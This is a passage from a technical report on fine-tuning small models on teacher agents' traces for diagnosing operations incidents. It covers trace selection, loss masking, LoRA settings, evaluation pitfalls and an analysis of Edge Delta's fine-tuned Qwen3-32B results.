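| *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* | Qwen3-8B | 5.1% (83,448) | 12.4% (264,207) |
| *Terminal-World* | Qwen3-8B | 10.1% (2,300) | 12.4% (2,300) |
| *Terminal-World* | Qwen3-14B | 15.7% (2,300) | 18.0% (2,300) |
| *Terminal-Universe*, one project per task | Qwen3.5-27B | 56.4% (25,400) | 56.0% (35,100) |
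| *Terminal-Universe*, two projects per task | Qwen3.5-27B | 55.4% (3,500) | 53.2% (7,100) |

The first row has the largest gap, but its mixed set was more than three times as large, so the effect of failed traces can't be separated from the effect of size. Terminal-World compared sets of equal size, and the mixed set still did better with both students. However, each 2.3-point gap is a difference of only two of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is too small to settle whether including failed traces helps.

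Terminal-World's students also did worse when the team trained them to avoid the failed traces. The 8B model fell to 9.0%, below its score when the team left those traces out. A failed trace usually contains many sensible steps, and this method discouraged them along with the mistakes.

Terminal-Universe's students gained nothing from failed traces, which may have hurt them on the harder tasks, which involve two projects. The gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. These students also started at 46%, whereas Qwen3-8B starts at about 2.5%. Perhaps a very weak student benefits from almost any competent-looking example, while a stronger one needs good examples.

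Yang and colleagues reported results that complicate that explanation. They trained students on 2,500 failed traces from the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. The 32B student reached 16.1%, slightly above one trained on 8,100 successful Claude Opus 4.6 traces, but the 8B student reached only 3.5%. The smaller model may not have been able to separate the useful steps from the mistakes.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out machine learning experiments, compared training on an unfiltered set of runs with training on only the runs that had improved on a baseline program. The filtered set produced the better student.

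Lowering the standard for inclusion changes both the quality and the number of traces. To isolate the effect of quality, a developer who publishes as March07 prepared several sets of 2,040 traces each. In one set, every trace had passed every check, while in others 20% or 38% were imperfect. The model cards give only training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. It was 0.277 for the all-pass set and 0.265 for March07's mixed set, but March07 warns that a lower loss doesn't mean a better agent. Without success rates, the comparison doesn't show which set is better.

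The number of traces probably matters more than their quality when a team has only a few hundred. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that doubling the set from 500 to 1,000 traces reduced the loss on reference traces about 18 times as much as selecting the best ones did. At 2,000 traces, selection had a larger and statistically significant effect. The study is only a rough guide because it concerns coding agents and measured loss rather than success.

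The wrong conclusion is the one part of a failed diagnosis that a student model shouldn't copy. A team could train the student on the earlier steps but not the conclusion, or repair the trace, which amounts to teaching from errors.

### Right answers or complete evidence

Requiring evidence closure as well as a right answer can be expensive. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that 100 GPT-5 traces from Online Boutique divide roughly as follows:

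| | Complete evidence | Incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 35 | 33 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 28 |

A team that requires closure would therefore discard nearly half of the right answers. A better teacher setup can reduce the number discarded, since GLM-5.1 reached closure more often in the Codex harness than in the plain loop. Collecting careful traces may be cheaper than filtering out careless ones.

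Nobody appears to have tested whether diagnostic traces with closure produce better students. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who asked whether the best agents also make the best teachers. They took 8,100 terminal tasks that four teachers had all solved, trained one student on each teacher's traces, and tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns | Actions preceded by a relevant look | 8B student | 32B student |
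|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The strongest teacher produced the weakest students, and the weakest teacher produced the strongest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often a teacher inspected something before acting on it. They define the *targeted observation ratio* (TOR) as

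TOR = actions preceded by a look at the same file or folder / all actions.

If an agent edits four files but has read only one of them beforehand, its TOR is 25%. Reading an unrelated file doesn't count.

Four teachers can differ in many ways, so a comparison within one teacher is more convincing. Yang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 five times on each of a set of hard tasks. From the same tasks, they built three training sets of 1,100 successful traces each, choosing traces with high TOR, with low TOR or at random. The 32B student scored 14.6% with the high-TOR set, 13.8% with the random set and 11.8% with the low-TOR set. Most of the gain came from avoiding careless traces, since picking the most careful ones added less than a point over random choice.

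In another test, some of the teacher's turns were left out of what the 32B student learned to predict. Leaving out the turns in which the teacher looked at relevant material lowered the student's score from 20.6% to 17.2%, while leaving out the same number of random turns lowered it only to 19.1%.

GPT-5's behaviour on Cloud-OpsBench resembles Claude's here. Its investigations are short and often skip a check, but still reach the right answer. A student model that copies these shortcuts may lack the knowledge that made them safe for the teacher. Evidence closure is a more natural test for diagnosis than TOR, because nearly every step in diagnosis is an observation and the agent changes nothing until somebody repairs the system.

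RSI-Dojo offers some further support for selecting traces by the agent's behaviour. It trained one model on traces selected this way and another on traces selected by their results, then tested both in 12 settings. The behaviour-selected model had the higher overall score (30.66 against 26.13) and completed a training run in all 12 settings, while the outcome-selected model did so in 10. But the behaviour-selected model improved on the starting point in only seven settings, against eight for the other model, so its advantage came from completing runs more reliably.

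### Dead ends

Even a successful trace usually contains steps that didn't help solve the problem. Removing them shortens the examples and teaches the student to work more directly. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a study of coding agents, students trained on shortened solution paths solved more software issues than students trained on raw successful runs (37.8% versus 33.6% for a 4B model, and 59.2% versus 56.4% for a 30B model). Both models also took about a tenth fewer steps.

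Yang and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. For the same hard tasks, they trained one student on DeepSeek-V3.2's shortest successful traces and another on its longest, which contained more errors and recoveries. The 32B student scored 13.9% after training on the shortest traces and 12.7% after training on the longest.

*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, argues instead that keeping only successful traces can remove the interactions from which a model learns to diagnose and adapt. Luo and colleagues' survey gives a software example in which an agent replaces an outdated function throughout a program, finds that this breaks something else, reverses the change and makes a smaller one. A shortened trace would contain only the smaller change and would not show that the obvious solution had failed.

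Terminal-Universe kept some of these recoveries. In sessions with several rounds of requests, it cut off failures at the end but kept those the agent later repaired. Nearly 70% of the 3,079 sessions contained such a repair. Adding the sessions to the training set raised the student's score on a benchmark of long coding sessions from 18.4 to 21.0. The sessions also gave the student practice with several requests in a row, so the recoveries may not have caused the gain.

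For diagnosis, it seems sensible to distinguish between kinds of dead end. A model learns nothing from repeated calls, so a team can safely remove most of them. A wrong theory that the agent abandons because of new evidence is more valuable, particularly since Clark and colleagues found that agents often cling to the first plausible anomaly. Some dead ends start with the agent's own mistake. Wang and colleagues describe agents that test a connection on the wrong port, see it fail, and treat the failure as a symptom of the incident. Such a trace is useful only if the agent later notices the error.

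Length limits can unintentionally remove difficult investigations. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) kept only 38,382 (24.7%) of 155,144 successful coding traces, mainly because of a 32,768-token limit and deduplication. About 35% of the raw traces in ML-AutoResearch exceeded the same limit, and a student trained only on complete traces did better than one whose training set included traces cut off at the limit. Hard incidents tend to take more steps. GLM-5.1 averaged 7.4 steps on Online Boutique and 10.2 on the larger TrainTicket. A strict limit may therefore leave a student with mostly easy examples.

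### More incidents or more runs

A team with a fixed budget can run the teacher on new incidents or run it again on old ones. The Terminal-Universe team started with 17,558 environments, each with one task and one solution, and doubled the training set in three ways. Their student scored 53.2% with the original set:

- 56.0% after adding new environments
- 53.8% after adding a second task in each environment
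- 53.9% after adding a second solution to each task

Scores varied by about two to four points between repeated runs, so the differences are modest. The result still makes sense because a second solution in the same environment largely repeats what the student has already seen. The ZGCM-1 team took a similar view and used at most two runs per task.

Repeated runs are more useful for hard problems. Together AI's teacher solved 62.9% of one group of coding tasks on the first attempt and 80.3% at least once in eight attempts. Repeated runs also show which problems are too easy. The SWE-Master team kept only issues that the teacher sometimes solved and sometimes failed, assuming that a student learns little from the rest.

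In operations, the equivalent of a new environment is a new system, or at least a different type of fault. Cloud-OpsBench covers only two systems, so running a teacher several times on every incident would produce thousands of traces about the same two applications. A team with few traces, such as the 256 transcripts Edge Delta used, has even more reason to draw them from different incidents.

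## Preparing the training examples and running the fine-tuning

A selected trace is a log of someone else's investigation, so before training on it, a team has to rewrite it as the text the student will read and write when it investigates alone, and mark the parts the student should learn to produce. The team then decides how much of the model to change, how strongly and for how long. Operations research provides little direct evidence on these choices, so most comparisons come from agents that work on legal documents, code, websites or single tool calls.

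### From a trace to a training example

The currency Service trace would become a training example with five parts:

1. The system prompt, which holds the harness's standing instructions.
2. The tool descriptions, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments in a fixed format.
3. The user's turn, which reports that currency conversion is failing.
4. Three pairs of turns. In each pair, the assistant's turn contains the reasoning and a tool call, and the tool's turn contains the output.
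5. The last assistant turn, which submits the diagnosis.

*A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) includes a system prompt for an agent that diagnoses Kubernetes incidents. The prompt describes the agent's role and goals, lists tools for alerts, Kubernetes commands, metrics, request records and logs, and includes an instruction to avoid unsupported assumptions.

A chat template, a small formatting program that comes with the model, joins the parts of each training example into one text and marks where each turn starts and ends and who wrote it. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training library, the library applies the template to conversations automatically and accepts tool calls, tool outputs and tool descriptions in the same example.

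Training examples should match the input the student will receive in use. If the production harness uses different tool names or output layouts, the student will have trained on text that never appears in production. The same is true of any help that only the teacher received, such as the guidelines that the Terminal-World team deleted before training. *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of agents that develop machine learning programs, also removed the teacher's written guidance but kept the task, tools, actions and real tool outputs.

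The student has to write an end-of-turn marker after every tool call to signal that the harness should run the call. If the training text lacks the marker or has the wrong one, the student may keep writing and make up the tool's output. Hugging Face warns that some untuned models need this marker set by hand for their answers to end properly.

### The loss

Training tries to reduce the loss, which adds up the student's prediction errors one token at a time:

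L(θ) = − Σᵢ mᵢ · log pθ(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

- θ stands for the weights of the student that training can change.
- yᵢ is the token at position i in the example.
- pθ(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the student gives to this token after reading all the tokens before it.
- log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive.
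- mᵢ is the mask. It is 1 if the student should learn to produce the token and 0 if not.
- Σᵢ adds up the results for all positions in the example.

A trained token adds 0.11 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.61 if it is 0.01. Training programs usually divide the sum by the number of trained tokens so that losses for long and short examples are comparable.

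Masked tokens are left out of the loss but stay in the input. The student still uses every log line to predict the next tool call, but it isn't trained to predict the log lines themselves. The training program labels each token with the correct answer, then replaces the labels of masked tokens with a number that the loss calculation skips (−100 by default in Hugging Face's library).

### Masking the tool outputs

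The table covers a hypothetical investigation with eight tool calls of 80 tokens each, eight outputs of 600 tokens each and a diagnosis of 40 tokens. It leaves out the system prompt and the description of the symptoms, which teams normally mask.

| Part | Tokens | Share of the loss, unmasked | Share of the loss, outputs masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 640 | 11.7% | 94.1% |
| Tool outputs | 4,800 | 87.6% | 0% |
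| Diagnosis | 40 | 0.7% | 5.9% |

Without a mask, about 88% of the tokens that count towards the training loss are logs and other outputs, which the student will never have to write. Tokens that the student already predicts well have little effect on the weights, but operational data contain many tokens that nobody could predict, such as timestamps and Pod names. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) argues that trying to fit identifiers, product names and random strings uses up training capacity without teaching the agent anything useful for its actions.

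Real traces vary a good deal. NVIDIA's tutorial *Multi-Turn Agent (Tool-Calling) SFT with NeMo AutoModel* trains on 127 of the 502 tokens in a short conversation about share prices.

The clearest test of masking used traces from a 9-billion-parameter agent that searches legal documents. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained small students on these traces with AgentTune, the agent-training library they present in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The table gives the percentage of questions each student answered correctly on its first response. The first test covered commercial contracts, and the second covered cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

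| Training | Contracts, 0.5B student | Court cases, 1.5B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| Final answers only | 28.5 | 33.1 |
| Questions and answers with reasoning | 36.5 | 44.2 |
| Whole traces, unmasked | 41.0 | 49.5 |
| Whole traces, tool outputs masked | 45.8 | 55.4 |

Masking added 4.8 points on the contracts and 5.9 on the court cases. On the contracts, the unmasked student found more of the correct material (58.2% recall, against 52.6% with masking), but more of what it returned was wrong (39.4% precision, against 48.5%). The team stresses that all its figures are internal comparisons. Legal search differs from diagnosis in many ways, but both kinds of agent read long passages to find a few relevant facts.

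*Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a similar result for a small model trained on traces of online research. Its average score was 26.2% without these traces, 27.5% with unmasked traces and 29.6% when the team masked the tool outputs, system prompt and user's question. Masking the system prompt and question was meant to stop the model from fitting the exact wording of the prompts. When a model is learning to use a calculator or code interpreter, masking the tool's output also helps to stop it from memorising results that it should compute, which is why *AgentMath* (2025) masks the interpreter's output.

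### An argument for leaving the outputs in

Learning to predict a tool's output might also help the student, since guessing what a command will return takes some idea of how the system works. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Mask the Environment* on 50,000 terminal traces, in which outputs made up about 45% of the tokens. They weighted the loss on output tokens by λ. With λ = 0, the student learned only the teacher's reasoning and commands. With λ = 1, the outputs counted as much as the commands.

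After supervised fine-tuning, results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were similar with and without masking the outputs. The 4B student solved 4.5% of tasks per attempt with the mask and 4.4% without it. The 8B student did somewhat better with the mask, solving 9.2% compared with 7.9% without it.

Both groups of students then went through the same reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores given to its own attempts. Afterward, the unmasked 4B student took the lead, at 7.2% against 5.6%. The unmasked 8B student still trailed on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but was more likely to succeed at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). The team also found that training on commands alone had left the student worse at predicting terminal output than it had been before any training.

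Some of the gain may come from a side effect of the extra training, such as more varied behaviour, rather than from knowledge of the system. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the true outputs in this kind of training with outputs from other steps. The agents still solved a wider range of tasks over 64 attempts, even though this training signal carried no information about the environment.

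Masking the outputs is the better-supported choice for a team that plans to stop after supervised fine-tuning, but a team that will continue with reinforcement learning has reason to try training with and without masking. The 16-attempt figure is less relevant to a diagnostic agent, which usually gets one attempt per incident.

The mask should cover only the tool outputs, so that the student still trains on the turns in which the teacher chose to gather evidence. As described in the previous section, a student scored lower when Yang and colleagues left those turns out of the loss.

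A mistake in the mask is easy to miss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training agents, mentions a masking bug that silently ruined a fine-tuning run and recommends knowing for every token whether the model or the environment produced it. A team can check the mask before training by printing a few examples with the trained tokens highlighted.

### The weight of the diagnosis

Even with the outputs masked, the diagnosis in the constructed case makes up only about 6% of the tokens the student learns to write. If the teacher also wrote 100 tokens of reasoning before each call, the share would fall below 3%. Yet the diagnosis is the part that engineers act on, and only a few of its 40 tokens name the component and the fault.

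The mask can also take values other than 0 and 1. AgentTune gives reasoning and final answers a weight of 1 and tool calls a weight of 2, on the grounds that a malformed call does more harm than imprecise prose. In the constructed case, this weighting would cut the diagnosis to 3% of the loss. A team could instead give the diagnosis extra weight, but the diagnosis is also the easiest part to memorise, especially when the training set contains several traces of the same incident. Lee and colleagues criticise ordinary fine-tuning for spreading its signal over both the procedure and the decision, and they add a training stage aimed at the final decision.

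### Whole traces or single steps

A team can train on each trace as one example, with every assistant turn included in the loss, or make a separate example for each assistant turn. In the second format, everything before the turn becomes the masked prompt. Greyling's *Agentic Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes a hobby-scale version in which 12 short traces became 24 examples. A trace with one tool call produced one example that ended in the call and another that ended in the answer.

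Training on whole traces takes less compute than training on split ones. The constructed case has 5,480 tokens as a single example and 25,160 when split into nine, one for each call and one for the diagnosis. The split version is longer because each example repeats the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any earlier steps.

Single steps are the better format when the harness or chat template changes earlier text as the investigation goes on. Some harnesses shorten old outputs, and some chat templates remove or rewrite old reasoning, so a student trained on whole traces would get a different history in training than in use. NVIDIA notes that the standard Qwen3 template rewrites earlier assistant turns, so NVIDIA's usual method of finding the tokens to train on works only for conversations with one assistant turn. The company's software can also remove old reasoning from the prompt and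 train only on the last turn, to match what the model receives in use.

The format can also change how much weight the diagnosis gets relative to the calls. If the training program averages the loss within each example before combining the examples, the diagnosis counts as one example in nine, or 11%, compared with 6% in the whole trace.

A third format leaves out the investigation. In *OpsLLM*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) caused failures in Online Boutique and condensed each failure's telemetry from about 60 megabytes to a 20-kilobyte prompt. A large model, Qwen-Max, then wrote step-by-step reasoning from that summary to the cause. If it named the wrong cause, it reflected and tried again, and a second check removed illogical reasoning. This produced 596 examples, which the team combined with 14,431 questions and answers from manuals and websites. The resulting model can reason about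 evidence that someone else has prepared, but these examples contain no tool calls, so it can't learn from them where to look.

### Written reasoning

Results from web agents support including the teacher's reasoning in the loss. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (2024), Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on two larger models' successful traces from WorkArena, a benchmark of routine office work such as filling in forms. They compared training sets of equal size in which all, some or none of the traces included reasoning. The set with reasoning in every trace produced the best agent, with a success rate nearly 15% above the untuned model's and almost 5% above that of the next best agent.

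Edge Delta made the opposite choice for its diagnostic model and trained it only on tool calls and final answers, though it didn't compare this with training on reasoning. Leaving the reasoning out keeps the student from copying explanations that may not be the real basis of the teacher's actions. This matters most when the teacher already knew the answer. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) trained a model to investigate accidents and server failures. The teacher, GPT-6 Sol, had seen the official analysis before it planned the investigations in the training traces. The researchers acknowledge that the requests in these traces follow the order of the argument in that analysis rather than free exploration. The notes in such a trace may make the search look more purposeful than a real one.

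As a compromise, NVIDIA's software can keep the reasoning in the text but mask it from the loss, so the student reads earlier reasoning without learning to write any. This is a poor fit for an agent that must produce its own reasoning during an incident. A team whose traces lack reasoning should also check what the template does with them, because some templates insert an empty reasoning block into such turns, which trains the student to skip reasoning. NVIDIA provides a separate option to mask these empty blocks.

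### Traces that don't fit

Every token in the example, including the masked outputs, takes up space in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Training often uses a smaller limit to save memory. Bi and colleagues used a limit of 32,000 tokens, and *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), a study of coding agents, used 64,000.

Cutting off the end of a long trace is the simplest remedy but usually the worst for diagnosis. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the constructed case would keep the first six calls and their outputs but lose nearly all of the last two checks and the whole diagnosis. The student model would then be trained to start investigations but not to finish them.

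Another option is to discard traces that are too long, which NVIDIA's software can do automatically. This keeps every example complete, but it tends to remove the harder incidents, for the reasons given in the previous section. NVIDIA warns that its length setting has no effect unless the user switches on truncation or padding, so by default long traces pass through uncut and may exceed the machine's memory.

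The third option is to shorten the tool outputs and keep all the steps. Caccia and colleagues trimmed web pages until each prompt fitted the student's context window, then discarded examples that had lost key information, such as the identifier of the field that the teacher filled in. The equivalent loss in a diagnostic trace would be a log excerpt missing the line that the next step relies on. Training on such an example would teach the student to state facts that aren't in its input. The harness should shorten outputs in the same way during real incidents. Edge Delta's model failed on some general test incidents because the inputs, including a 500-kilobyte log, exceeded its window of 131,000 tokens.

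### LoRA or full fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, training can change every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) writes the result for each table of weights as

W = W₀ + (α / r) · B · A

W₀ is the original table, and A and B are two narrow tables whose product is the same size as W₀. The rank r is the length of their shorter side, and α is a fixed number that scales the addition. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, full fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA with a rank of 16 adjusts 131,072, or about 0.8% as many.

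NVIDIA's example for a 3B model uses one graphics processor for LoRA and eight for full fine-tuning, although one with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough for full fine-tuning. QLoRA, the quantised form of LoRA, stores the frozen weights less precisely, typically in 4 bits each instead of 16. This reduces the weights of a 32B model from about 64 gigabytes to about 16, not counting the memory needed for calculations. Edge Delta used QLoRA for its 32B model.

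Freezing the original weights may also protect the student's existing abilities. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B with three public datasets of tool calls. The table shows the percentage of test examples in which the model produced exactly the right calls.

| Data set | Untuned | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6 | 80.4 | 88.0 |
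| ToolACE | 28.1 | 22.8 | 30.4 |
| Glaive | 45.3 | 44.1 | 47.6 |

LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on all three, and full fine-tuning made the model worse on two. The team tested only one model size and set the learning rate for full fine-tuning to a tenth of the LoRA rate, so other settings might have narrowed the gap. The test also checked only whether the model made the right call for a given request, which is a small part of an investigation. For a team with a few hundred or a few thousand traces, LoRA is still a sensible first choice. It costs less, did better in this comparison, and leaves the original model available if the result is disappointing.

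### Learning rate and epochs

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. If it is too low, the student hardly changes, and if it is too high, it can lose abilities it had before. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Four published runs with LoRA used these settings:

| Source | Student | Rank | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-at-Scale | Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 0.0001 | 1 |
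| Laskar and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | 32 | 0.0001 | up to 2 |
| *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 0.0001 or 0.00002 | 3 |
| Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents | several small models | 8 to 32 | 0.00002 | 5 |

In operations, He and colleagues used a rank of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00003. Bi and colleagues used a rank of 16 and two epochs. All of these runs set α to twice the rank, except perhaps He and colleagues'. Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about 0.0001 for LoRA, higher than the usual rate for full fine-tuning, because LoRA trains only the new weights.

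A default learning rate that works for one student model and data set may fail for another, as the two rates in the third row show. The team trained three models on three sets of tool calls with identical settings, and the one trained on APIGen did very poorly until they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its original value. Laskar and colleagues had no such trouble at the higher rate with xLAM, which comes from the same APIGen project, but they used different models and a different rank.

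More epochs don't reliably help either. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) measured this on mathematics problems. A 7B model solved 90.4% after one epoch and 88.0% after two. A 1.5B model fell from 83.2% before training to 75.1% after one epoch, and recovered only to 77.6% after three. The training examples taught the models when to reason at length, not how to solve problems, but the drop shows that fine-tuning on correct examples can still make a small model less accurate.

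The number of updates is also worth checking, because epochs vary in length. Bi and colleagues made 546 updates in two epochs over 545 traces. SWE-at-Scale made nearly 1,700 in a single epoch over 13,407 examples, in batches of eight. With only a few hundred traces, training is quick enough for a team to try several learning rates and durations and compare the results.

### Why a low loss can mislead

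Loss is not a reliable way to compare these runs, because a low loss, even on held-out traces, is a poor guide to whether the student can do the job. Teams usually measure loss on held-out traces, which they keep out of the training set, because a falling loss on the training traces may only mean that the student is memorising them.

Caccia and colleagues trained their web agent at several learning rates and tested how well each resulting agent predicted the experts' traces and how many tasks it completed. On new versions of familiar tasks, the agent that was worst at predicting the traces completed the most tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, all the agents predicted the traces about equally well, but one almost completely lost the ability to do the tasks.

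The team read that agent's traces at three points in its training. It performed best after 5,120 examples. After 10,240, it completed only one task, probably by luck. It had mostly stopped writing down its reasoning, and it began every attempt at one type of task by clicking on the same element, a324, which came from the prompt's example of how to format an answer. It was still doing this after 15,360 examples.

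The study is from 2024 and used an older model, but there are two reasons to expect the same mismatch in diagnosis. First, the loss averages over many tokens of unequal importance. Suppose that the right component name in the constructed case is a single token, and that a student gives it a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9. This will usually make the diagnosis wrong, but it raises the average loss over the 680 trained tokens by less than 0.007. A slight improvement in how the student words its tool calls could easily offset that increase.

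The second reason is that the student predicts each step from the expert's earlier steps when the loss is calculated, but from its own earlier steps during a real incident. If its second tool call is poor, the third step starts from a situation the expert never met, and errors can build up over the remaining steps. Held-out traces can't reveal this buildup because each step follows the expert's correct history.

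Testing single tool calls is better than relying on the loss, but in diagnosis it would also penalise a student for taking another good route. NVIDIA's software can prompt the student for the next call at points in recorded conversations and compare it with the recorded one. In the currency incident, reading the configuration file is as sound as describing the Service, but it wouldn't match the recorded call. NVIDIA's sample configuration also takes its 128 test conversations from the same part of the data set that it trains on, so a team that copied it unchanged would partly be measuring what the student had memorised.

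The more reliable method is to save the student at several points during training, run each version as an agent on validation incidents in the production harness, and score its diagnoses and evidence. Bi and colleagues did something similar. They chose the version from the end of the second epoch because the loss on their validation cases had levelled off by then and because it was the most accurate on those cases at deciding whether the evidence was strong enough to close the investigation.

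A small validation set makes this choice uncertain. With 50 incidents and an accuracy of about 50%, chance alone moves a score by some seven points in either direction, so the version that scores best often does so partly by chance. Its validation score will then be too high, and the team needs a separate set of test incidents to measure the gain. Bi and colleagues chose their fine-tuned model before they ran any version on the test cases.

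## How much small models have gained

The largest published gains come from tests whose incidents closely resemble the training incidents. On these tests, small models have gone from diagnosing a few per cent of incidents to diagnosing most of them. Gains on other incidents are smaller and less certain. Most of the evidence from operations comes from three studies, two of which added reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much the traces alone contributed.

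### A company's own incidents

Edge Delta, which sells monitoring software and AI agents for operations, ran the simplest of the three tests in July 2026. It fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 256 transcripts of investigations by its own agents, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It then tested four models in the same harness, with seven read-only tools and up to 20 steps. Each model investigated 30 incidents from company transcripts not used in training and 20 generic scenarios from sev1-bench, the company's open benchmark.

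Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each answer named the real cause. The number of correct diagnoses is a clearer measure than the average score, because a wrong diagnosis still earns 0.29 if the answer recommends no forbidden action.

| Model | Company incidents, average score | Correct, of 30 | Generic scenarios, average score | Correct, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 0.67 | 16 | 0.61 | 9 |
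| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 28 | 0.71 | 12 |
| Untuned model with 235 billion parameters | 0.90 | 26 | 0.79 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 30 | 1.00 | 20 |

On the company's incidents, the fine-tuned model solved all 16 that the untuned model solved and 12 more. If training had made no difference, all 12 changes would go the same way only about once in 2,000 tries, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The fine-tuned model also solved three incidents that the 235-billion-parameter model missed, and missed one that the larger model solved, but these differences are too few to show which model is better.

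It is less clear which other incidents the gain extends to. Edge Delta split its transcripts with a hash, which works much like a random draw, so similar incidents can appear in both the training and test sets, although no transcript does. Among the 30 test incidents, 11 have names that refer to something called "rollup", and four of those concern refused connections. Six of the 12 incidents that training added form three pairs with nearly the same name. One pair concerns startup probes (the checks that tell Kubernetes whether a program has finished starting), one concerns malformed secrets (stored passwords or keys), and one concerns alerts that failed to reach the right person. With so many near-repeats among 30 incidents, the 256 training transcripts very likely contain more of them.

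A model that recognises past failures is useful to a company whose failures recur, but the score of 0.95 mostly reflects performance on familiar failures. Training on the oldest transcripts and testing on the newest would have given a better idea of how well the model handles future failures.

The answer key raises a smaller doubt. Edge Delta left repairs out of its main score because its transcripts record diagnoses better than repairs, which suggests that the correct answers came from the same agents that supplied the training data. A fine-tuned model could then earn credit for repeating those agents' mistakes. GPT-5.5 agreed with all 30 answers without training on the transcripts, so such mistakes are probably rare. Its perfect score also means the test was too easy to show how far ahead GPT-5.5 is.

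Both of the fine-tuned model's misses involved ByConity, a database for large-scale analysis. In each case, the model found the parts that were failing but blamed the application instead of Kubernetes:

- Karpenter, a tool that adds and removes machines to match demand, had judged a machine underused and evicted the ByConity Pod running on it. The model found the dead Pod and the failures that followed, blamed timeouts and a lack of resources, and recommended a restart.
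- Kubernetes could not place some Pods because no machine met their placement rules, so a queue of incoming data backed up. The model took the stalled update for a faulty new version and recommended going back to the old one, which would not have helped.

The 235-billion-parameter model solved the first of these, and only GPT-5.5 solved the second.

### Twelve correct answers against nine

The generic scenarios are the better test of whether the model learned to investigate, since they have nothing to do with the company's data. Edge Delta presents the result there, 12 correct answers against 9, as a sign that the model holds up on unfamiliar ground. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

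√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.16

The difference is 15 points, which is no larger than its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 points worse to about 46 points better.

That calculation doesn't account for both models having faced the same 20 scenarios. A fairer comparison uses only the scenarios that one model solved and the other didn't. Edge Delta lists individual results only for its own incidents, but in the best case for the fine-tuned model, it solved everything the untuned model solved, plus three more. If training had no effect, each of those three would be like a coin toss, and three tosses all land the same way one time in four. If the fine-tuned model instead gained seven scenarios and lost four, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

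A team needs about 170 incidents per model to detect a true improvement from 45% to 60% in four experiments out of five, by the usual formula for two separate groups. Testing both models on the same incidents usually reduces that number, but not to 20.

Edge Delta also scored every answer by searching it for exact keywords. By this measure, the fine-tuned model averaged 0.60 on the company's incidents and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.79, a gap of 0.19 instead of 0.05. The keyword search rejected nine of GPT-5.5's answers that the judge had accepted, so its strictness explains some of the change.

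On the generic scenarios, however, the keyword search passed nine of the fine-tuned model's answers and only one of the untuned model's, a much larger gain than the judge's grades showed. Training may have taught the model to end by stating the specific fault in an engineer's terms. A keyword search can detect such a statement, but a judge can pass an answer without one. Engineers would welcome that change, but it affects how the model reports a cause more than how it finds one.

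On the generic scenarios, the fine-tuned model treated harmless events as faults, including a scheduled data job and an outage that the payment company Stripe had already acknowledged. It also merged several simultaneous incidents into one imaginary chain of effects. These mistakes are consistent with its training data, because transcripts of single, solved incidents give a model little practice at recognizing harmless events or separating simultaneous incidents.

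### Diagnosis from one prepared prompt

Edge Delta's model had to choose its own checks. In the other two studies, the model only had to interpret one prepared summary.

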